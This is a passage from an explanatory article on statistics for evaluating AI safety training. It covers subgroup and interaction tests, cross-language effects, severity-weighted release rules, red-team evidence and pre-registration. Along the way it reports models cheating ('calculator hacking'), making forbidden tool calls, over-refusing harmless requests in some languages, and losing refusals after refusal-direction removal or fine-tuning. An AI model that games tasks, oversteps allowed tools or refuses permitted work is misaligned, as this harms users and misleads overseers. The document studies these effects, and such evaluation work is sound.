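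The predicted rates were less reliable. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, such as how tools behaved.

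Williams and colleagues compared whole releases, not models with and without safety training. A developer could estimate the effect of safety training by replaying the same conversations with two copies of a checkpoint, only one of which had received the training. Outsiders could do this with open models and public chat collections. Predictions from public chats were weaker but still useful in the OpenAI study.

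### Testing whether effects differ

In a controlled training experiment, the effect on disguised requests minus the effect on plain requests is an interaction, which is $2-20=-18$ points in the opening example. The earlier regression can estimate it if Trained × Disguised replaces Treated × Post as the product term. A difference-in-differences study needs both plain and disguised untargeted comparison prompts, because a new judge or greater capability may affect each kind differently.

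To find out whether training affects two kinds of prompts differently, researchers need to test the difference between the two effects. A common mistake is to test each effect separately and compare which ones are statistically significant. Suppose training raises the safe-response rate from 70 to 80 percent on 1,000 English prompts and from 70 to 79 percent on 100 Thai prompts. The English gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about ±4 and is statistically significant, while the Thai gain of 9 points has a margin of ±12 and is not. These results don't show that the training works only in English, because the difference between the gains is 1 point, with a margin of ±13.

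Clinical researchers know that a significant result in one subgroup but not in another doesn't show that the treatment effects differ. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, describe an invented trial in which a blood-pressure drug reduces deaths by 27 percent among 500 older patients and by 29 percent among 260 younger ones. Only the result for older patients is significant, but a test of the interaction gives a p-value of 0.89, so there is no evidence that the drug's effect depends on age. According to *p value variability and subgroup testing*, if a treatment works equally well in two halves of a study that had an 80 percent chance of detecting the overall effect, there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one half will show a significant result.

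*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the reporting of randomised trials, recommends reporting the difference between subgroup effects with a confidence interval and listing every subgroup examined. It also warns that tests of interaction usually have low power. If the prompts are split equally between two kinds, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many prompts, and detecting a difference half as large as the average effect takes sixteen times as many.

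Researchers lose less of that power if they don't cut a continuous characteristic into categories. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends, for example, testing cholesterol level as a number instead of as low, medium or high. For prompts, the characteristic might be length or a rating of how well the request hides its purpose.

Testing many kinds of prompt also produces false discoveries. If training affects 20 categories equally and a researcher compares each with the overall effect at the usual 5 percent level, on average one category will appear different by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 64 percent. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* advises limiting the number of subgroups and reporting how many false positives to expect. Choosing the categories before seeing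 the results, and ideally registering them, prevents a researcher from picking the most striking ones afterwards.

*Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* recommends correcting for the number of tests in one of two ways. Controlling the family-wise error rate limits the chance of even one false positive. The simplest method divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 categories would need a p-value below 0.0025. Controlling the false-discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. A standard procedure ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, then reports every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and no others passed, this procedure would report all three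 differences, while dividing the threshold by 20 would leave only the first.

When researchers don't know which kinds of prompt have larger or smaller effects, they can use a causal forest to search for them. It builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the prompts (by language, length or topic, for instance) so that the estimated effects in the two groups differ as much as possible. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, each tree uses some of the data to choose the splits and the rest to estimate the effects. The search is easier with prompts than with patients because a researcher can give the same prompt to the model with and without safety training, as often as needed, whereas a patient receives either the drug or the placebo. Any pattern the forest finds still needs testing on new prompts.

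In the figures from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, only Airavata-7B clearly protects disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, yet they conclude that models of every origin do. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 9.0 percent of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2 percent of all hateful prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe answers, 0.05 percent, on prompts about mental disability. A test of the interaction between group and model would have shown that the models did not share this pattern.

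### The cost of safety alignment in different languages

Two 2026 studies tested whether a safety measure has the same effect in every language, but only one changed the models' weights. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, researchers edited four released models to remove their refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse. They gave the original and edited versions 300 harmless prompts that look risky, in English and five other languages, and had a judge model choose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the edited version's win rate, so a cost of 50 percent means the judge favored neither version overall.

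| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in five other languages | Difference | Difference with answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The researchers conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for people using languages other than English, but the results fit this conclusion for only two of the four models. In those two, the judge still preferred the original, safety-trained version in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. The editing may have damaged the models' answers in other ways, since the edited Gemma also scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower on general tests. The win rates therefore show that the effect of the edit varied by language,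 but not that safety training made these two models less helpful.

The gap between English and the other languages also depended on the kind of prompt. On 300 ordinary requests that gave no reason to refuse, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. A study that averaged over borderline and ordinary prompts would have found a smaller gap than one that used only borderline prompts, and the size of that gap would have depended on the proportion of each kind.

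The same models' answers to harmful requests show why the interaction needs testing. Llama's refusal mechanism reduced unsafe answers by 25.1 percentage points in Thai and 16.8 in Korean, the largest and smallest reductions among the six languages. The published percentages imply 315 prompts per language, so if the answers are independent, the 8.3-point difference has a margin of error of about ±8.7 points and could be due to chance. Comparing the two most extreme languages makes a difference this large even more likely to arise by chance.

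In a separate experiment with actual safety training, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the other received 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The safety cost was 57.9 percent in English but averaged 41.6 percent in four other languages, so English safety data seems to have made the model overcautious mainly in English. The control copy's extra practice in other languages cannot explain this, because that practice should have raised the safety cost in those languages. But the experiment covers only one pair of runs on one small model.

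The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on safety can also vary by language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples translated into nine languages, with three training seeds for each language. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after training on the English examples, but after training on the Portuguese version, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. An English-only test would have missed the Portuguese result. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less compliant, possibly because the training had damaged it. Effects can also vary by harmful topic. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found no consistent overall effect of fine-tuning on safety, although one method made models less safe in all eleven hazard categories.

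### A safety instruction with opposite effects

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) studied only prompting. Llama 3.3 70B played groups of ten people living in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many people in each group received an added English instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which rises with sexual content and private thoughts and falls with protective speech.

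In the first experiment, with 150 runs, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. The abstract describes all the experiments as preregistered, but this one was exploratory. Fukui tested the effect in each language separately. Comparing the two effects directly gives a difference of 4.0 with a margin of about ±1.7, so the interaction in this model is unlikely to be due to chance.

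It is less clear that the Japanese groups became less safe. At the turn involving forced intimacy, 74 percent of the instructed Japanese agents refused, compared with 37 percent of the English ones. The index counts keywords, so more private thoughts can raise it even if harmful behaviour does not increase.

Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages and sorted the languages by whether the index had risen or fallen in the first stage, with eight in each group. Because of this sorting, the two groups' first-stage results could not overlap. Across all levels of the instruction, the index clearly fell in one group, but its rise in the other was not statistically significant. The groups differed significantly only in private thoughts, not in sexual content or protective speech. In 80 further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, the index did not rise in Japanese. The evidence for a reversal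 is therefore limited to one language in one model, but it is a good reason to test safety instructions in languages besides English.

Prompting can also have opposite effects within one language. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that naming forbidden actions in GPT-5.2's instructions increased forbidden tool calls by 21 to 29 percentage points in pharmaceutical, financial and software-operations tasks, but reduced them by 19 points in human resources tasks. Averaging the four areas equally would give an increase of about 14 points, which is too low for the first three areas and has the wrong sign for human resources.

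### One number for a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. If the developer publishes a single figure with its weights, others can criticise that judgement. With a long table of subgroup results, readers have to do the weighing themselves, and the developer can draw attention to the favourable rows.

An average can improve while one group of users becomes worse off, and equal averages can come from different behaviour, as EMERGE's behaviour profiles showed for harmful fine-tuning. One alternative is to report the worst group, the category or language with the smallest gain. This prevents a large gain in English from hiding a loss in Thai, but it is a much noisier measure.

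Suppose training raises the safe-response rate from 80 to 90 percent in each of 20 categories, and the developer tests 100 prompts per category. The margin of error is about ±2 points for the average effect of 10 points, but about ±10 for each category's estimate. The smallest of the 20 estimates will typically be close to 1 point, even though the training worked equally well in every category. Measuring every category as precisely as the average would take 40,000 prompts instead of 2,000. The developer can correct the bias from picking out the smallest estimate with fewer prompts, by using half of them to identify the worst category and the other half to measure its effect.

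A severity-weighted figure addresses a different problem, which is that some failures matter far more than others. Suppose training has these effects:

| Harmful requests | Share in use | Severity weight | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 99% | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Grave | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

The plain rate of unsafe answers falls from 9.9 to 5.0 percent, but expected harm per request, weighted by severity, rises from 0.199 to about 0.250. The training reduced harm overall only if a grave failure is less than 495 times as bad as a minor one. Nobody can measure that ratio from test scores, but a developer can publish the ratio it uses and show the value at which the conclusion changes.

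The weighted figure depends heavily on rare events. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2 percent with 80 percent power would take about 2,300 grave requests for each version of the model, or about 230,000 harmful requests if they were sampled in the proportions users send them. The developer should therefore test far more grave requests than users send, and restore the real proportions when calculating the average.

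For still rarer failures, even a large benchmark may provide almost no information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a reader's mind. It takes 138 safe answers in a row to halve the odds that a model fails once in 100 requests rather than once in 200. For a model that fails either once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, 520 safe answers in a row reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23 percent. By the same formula, it would take about 139,000 safe answers in a row to halve the odds that a model fails once in 100,000 requests rather than once in 200,000.

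Kaur, who works in the research arm of a security company, argues that skilled attackers can provide better evidence than more prompts. For example, a red-team campaign might succeed nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against an acceptably safe one. One failed campaign would then reduce the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The developer would learn almost nothing from the failure if the attackers succeeded equally often against both kinds of model.

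A developer can combine these measures in its release rule by requiring a minimum average gain, weighted to real use, and setting a maximum failure rate for a few grave categories. The model would have to pass both tests, so a large gain on common requests could not make up for a worse result on requests about nerve agents.

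## Does pre-registration make the results more trustworthy?

A researcher who tries several judges, prompt sets and checkpoints can report the combination that shows the largest gain from safety training. Similarly, a developer that sets its release rule after seeing the test results can choose a rule that the model passes. Pre-registration limits the researcher's freedom to choose this way, because the researcher publishes a time-stamped plan before seeing the results and readers can check the final report against it.

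### What clinical trials register

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, opened in 2000. Investigators enter a trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. They usually put the full analysis and the rule for stopping early in the trial's protocol, which they also write in advance. Committing to each of these in advance removes a different way of getting a false positive.

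- **Primary outcome:** the one result that decides whether the treatment worked. Investigators who name it in advance can't measure ten outcomes and report the best.
- **Sample:** how many patients can enter, and which ones. This stops investigators from later leaving out patients who did badly.
- **Analysis:** the statistical test and any adjustments, so that nobody can try several and keep the best.
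- **Stopping rule:** when the trial ends. An investigator who tests the data five times along the way, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines how trial results changed after registration became compulsory. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

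| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 registered trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent), which is close to the rate before 2000.

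This evidence is a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group, so other changes could explain the decline. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect, and the institute became more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a switch from placebos to active drugs as the comparison, because placebos were about equally common in both periods. They do not claim that registration caused the decline. The 8 percent may also be specific to this funder. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

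### How many analyses a few choices yield

Someone evaluating a safety intervention has more choices about how to design and analyze the study than a heart researcher does, and can try many of them in an afternoon. Each option in this table is defensible.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A public test, the developer's own, or both | 3 |
| System prompt | None, or the product's | 2 |
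| Sampling temperature (how random the answers are) | Zero, or the product's setting | 2 |
| Judge | A harm classifier, a refusal classifier, or a general model with a written policy | 3 |
| Threshold | Borderline answers count as safe, or as unsafe | 2 |
| Checkpoint | The last one, or the one with the best validation score | 2 |
| Model version | The first release, or the latest update | 2 |
| Exclusions | Keep unreadable answers, or drop them | 2 |

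Multiplying the options gives

$$3\times2\times2\times3\times2\times2\times2\times2=576 \text{ analyses}.$$

If the training had no effect, about 29 of the 576 analyses would be significant at the 5 percent level on average, and about 14 of those would show an improvement. The analyses share data, so the false positives would tend to cluster, but the analysis with the most favorable result would still exaggerate the effect.

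Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this exaggeration for a different treatment, which was rewriting the instructions given to a model that detects toxic comments. The best of 36 prompts raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 1.9 percentage points. They then resampled the test data to find how large the best gain would be if none of the prompts were better than the original. The average was 2.7 points, so the winning prompt gained less than would be expected from chance alone.

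Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a larger example. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates, like people's, drift towards a number they have just seen. Nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the truth, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the human range. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions rather than researchers' choices, but a researcher who reported only a few versions could still have reached almost any conclusion.

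### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro's proposed remedy is a registration form that covers these choices.

| Item | What the researcher records in advance |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | The exact version, access date, temperature, length limits and number of retries; for open models, the exact file |
| Prompts | Every instruction word for word, and how the agent retrieves any documents |
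| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Confirmatory and exploratory parts | Which analyses test a hypothesis, with the primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule |
| Judge and exclusions | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens to disagreements, refusals and malformed answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting to be compared, with a commitment to report them all |
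| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after a pilot, such as using harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90 percent |
| Sharing | Where the raw answers, data and code will appear |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

Pilot history is the most important addition to an ordinary trial registration. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not wrong, but the researcher may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer. The form is designed for experiments on finished models, so a study of safety training would also need to record the starting checkpoint, the safety data, the data that replaces it in the control branch and the number of training seeds.

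### What happened to registered predictions

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) contains an unusually full record of failed predictions. The paper audits six benchmarks that test whether a model can tell a safe situation from a dangerous one. In one example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. The study involved no safety training.

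On one benchmark, a rule that used only image size was right 82.3 percent of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. The benchmark's makers had taken the safe images from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tended to be larger. On a corrected set of 88 pairs, the rule scored 50 percent.

Barrios and Barrios wrote down the question, data, metrics and decision rule before each analysis, usually with explicit predictions. They list 30 failures, several of which are directly relevant to before-and-after safety scores.

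| Prediction | Result | Lesson for a before-and-after study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores from two types of processor agree within 0.05 in at least 95% of cases | 37 to 41% | Test both versions on the same hardware |
| Rewording the instruction changes a measure of ranking accuracy by at most 0.03 | For one model it ranged from 0.800 to 0.859 | Fix the wording |
| Every pair of judges agrees on at least 85% of answers | One pair agreed on 77% | Name the judge in advance |
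| A model's safety label matches its ordinary answer in at least 75% of scenes | 60% and 44% in the two models tested | Measure the behaviour users will see |

Other failed predictions counted against the researchers' own proposals. They expected an average of two small models to rank scenes better than one larger model, but it ranked them slightly worse, and the difference could have been due to chance.

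Marchenko and Somov registered five follow-up studies and also report predictions that failed. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that even informed researchers can be wrong about language models. A paper in which every prediction came true therefore deserves closer scrutiny, especially if nobody can check when the researchers made the predictions.

Barrios and Barrios froze the plans and scripts for their audit in their own files and recorded later changes, but they name no external registry, so outsiders cannot check when the plans were fixed. Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks has the same weakness because it relied on unregistered notes.

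OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 do have an outside time stamp, from a public registry called the Open Science Framework (OSF). Williams and colleagues filed a plan there on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and updated it on April 20, before looking at the real misbehaviour rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected two errors. The table gives the p-values at each stage for two comparisons. A small value favours the new forecasting method.

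| Stage | Against assuming no change | Against forecasts from difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved method, real rates unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected, real rates seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not call it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One of the errors they corrected had favoured their own method. Without the earlier plans, readers would see only the bottom row and could not tell how much the second comparison depended on which version of the analysis was used.

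Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, come closest to a registered difference-in-differences study of safety. They fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples, which can weaken refusals, and used English as the comparison for Korean. After fine-tuning, a safety classifier flagged 17.9 percent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 percent. The rise was 11.8 percentage points larger than in English, with a 95 percent interval from 6.8 to 16.7. They treat only three claims as confirmatory, and only for two of the three training seeds, because they had already seen the first seed's results.

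Their log of registered checks matters most for the human grading. One author read Korean answers without knowing which model wrote them, and neither of two registered readings detected a significant rise. Three native speakers from outside the team then detected one, at about 40 to 75 percent of the size the classifier had measured. The team registered the first of these outside readings only after the author's two had found no significant rise, and did not register the other two. The outside readers may well be right, since they read more answers or worked under better conditions, but the abstract does not mention the author's two earlier readings.

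### Counting every run and every answer

Clinical trials usually analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. This principle, called intention-to-treat, keeps researchers from comparing only the patients who tolerated the drug with everyone in the other group. For safety training, it means counting every planned training run and every answer.

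Suppose a developer trains five models with safety data and five without. Four of the safety-trained models give safe, coherent answers to 90 percent of harmful requests. The fifth collapses into gibberish and scores 10 percent. The models without safety data all score 80 percent. Leaving out the collapsed run gives an effect of +10 points, while including it gives $74-80=-6$. If the developer would retrain after a collapse, the pre-registered plan can make retraining part of the treatment, as long as the same rule applies to both groups and does not depend on the safety score.

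Unreadable answers can matter as much. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers before training, of which 20 are unreadable and 700 are safe. After training, 120 are unreadable and 748 are safe.

| Unreadable answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 71.4% | 85.0% | +13.6 points |
| Counted as unsafe | 70.0% | 74.8% | +4.8 |
| Counted as safe | 72.0% | 86.8% | +14.8 |

Researchers differ in how they handle invalid or unreadable answers. Barrios and Barrios counted invalid answers as wrong, which lowered one commercial model's score from about 82 to 79.2 percent. Marchenko and Somov dropped any test item on which at least one prompt produced an unreadable answer, which removed 93 of the 3,000 items in their multilingual test. All prompts are then compared on the same items, but a prompt that causes unreadable answers does not get a lower score for them.

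The registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical guidance, excluded empty answers, but the researchers later scored them as serious omissions. Under the registered analysis, the result for GPT-5.2 is not significant ($p=0.08$). The intention-to-treat principle arguably favours the later choice, but because the researchers published both analyses, readers can see that one model's result depends on how empty answers are treated.

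### Objections and replies

When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, Horton and colleagues wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro quotes them and replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because it removes the main obstacle to trying hundreds of versions.

A researcher can run an experiment first and register it afterwards. An outside time stamp doesn't rule this out, because it proves when the plan existed but not what the researcher had already seen. Test data that the researcher cannot yet have seen offer better protection. For example, an outside group can hold back the prompts until training has finished, or the plan can specify training seeds that nobody has run. Disclosing what the researcher already knows also helps. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompting, the researchers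 stated in the plan that a pilot had already shown the direction of the results for two hypotheses, and they later reported their expectations alongside the results.

Registration need not discourage discovery, even though researchers find many important behaviours by accident, because a plan only requires them to label such findings as exploratory. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that the Korean result persisted when they removed all Korean training data, and reported this as exploratory. A larger danger is that researchers register dozens of predictions and then emphasise the few that succeed, so a plan should name one primary outcome. It should also state how to interpret each possible result, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) did.

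Models can change or disappear after registration. The 16-language study in *Alignment Backfire* (2026) needed two documented updates because of model substitutions. A staged plan can name a backup judge and require it to regrade all saved answers if the first judge becomes unavailable.

Pre-registration protects against choosing results after seeing them, but the causal estimate still depends on the design, and a plan can't fix a poor comparison group. If economists had registered LaLonde's eight comparisons for women in advance, all eight estimates would still have been at least twice the experimental figure.

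### A model one-page plan

This plan uses the design proposed earlier, in which some categories of request wait for a second round of training. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does one round of refusal training raise the safe-response rate more in trained categories than in waiting ones? |
| Treatment | Refusal examples for 10 of 20 categories of harmful request, drawn at random; the other 10 wait for round two |
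| Models | One named checkpoint; five training seeds with the refusal examples and five sibling runs with the same number of steps on harmless data |
| Test prompts | 100 per category, written by an outside group and withheld until all training ends |
| Primary outcome | Percentage of answers that are both safe and coherent, one answer per prompt, at a fixed temperature and with no system prompt |
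| Judge | One open model with a fixed version, prompt and threshold; it grades all answers in random order |
| Main estimate | Average change in trained categories minus average change in waiting categories, averaged over seeds |
| Test and decision rule | Randomisation test across categories; report an effect if the two-sided p-value is below 0.05, and give the 95 percent interval either way |
| Precision | If changes vary between categories with a standard deviation of 8 points, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 10.6 points |
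| Spillover and placebo | Compare waiting categories with the sibling runs; in the siblings, the gap between the two sets of categories should stay near zero |
| Human check | Two graders, unaware of the model, grade 200 answers each from the starting, trained and sibling models |
| Harmless requests | Report the change in refusals on 500 harmless prompts |
| Missing results | Count every run; count unreadable answers as unsafe, then repeat with them counted as safe |
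| Stopping rule | Stop after ten runs; nobody sees test scores earlier; restart hardware failures from the last saved checkpoint |
| Changes | If the judge becomes unavailable, regrade everything with a named backup |
| Pilot history | List every earlier run, prompt set and judge, with the results already seen |
| Exploratory analyses | Effects by language, capability and degree of disguise; estimates in log-odds |
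| Publication | Time-stamp the plan on a public registry before training; publish all results, code and departures from the plan |
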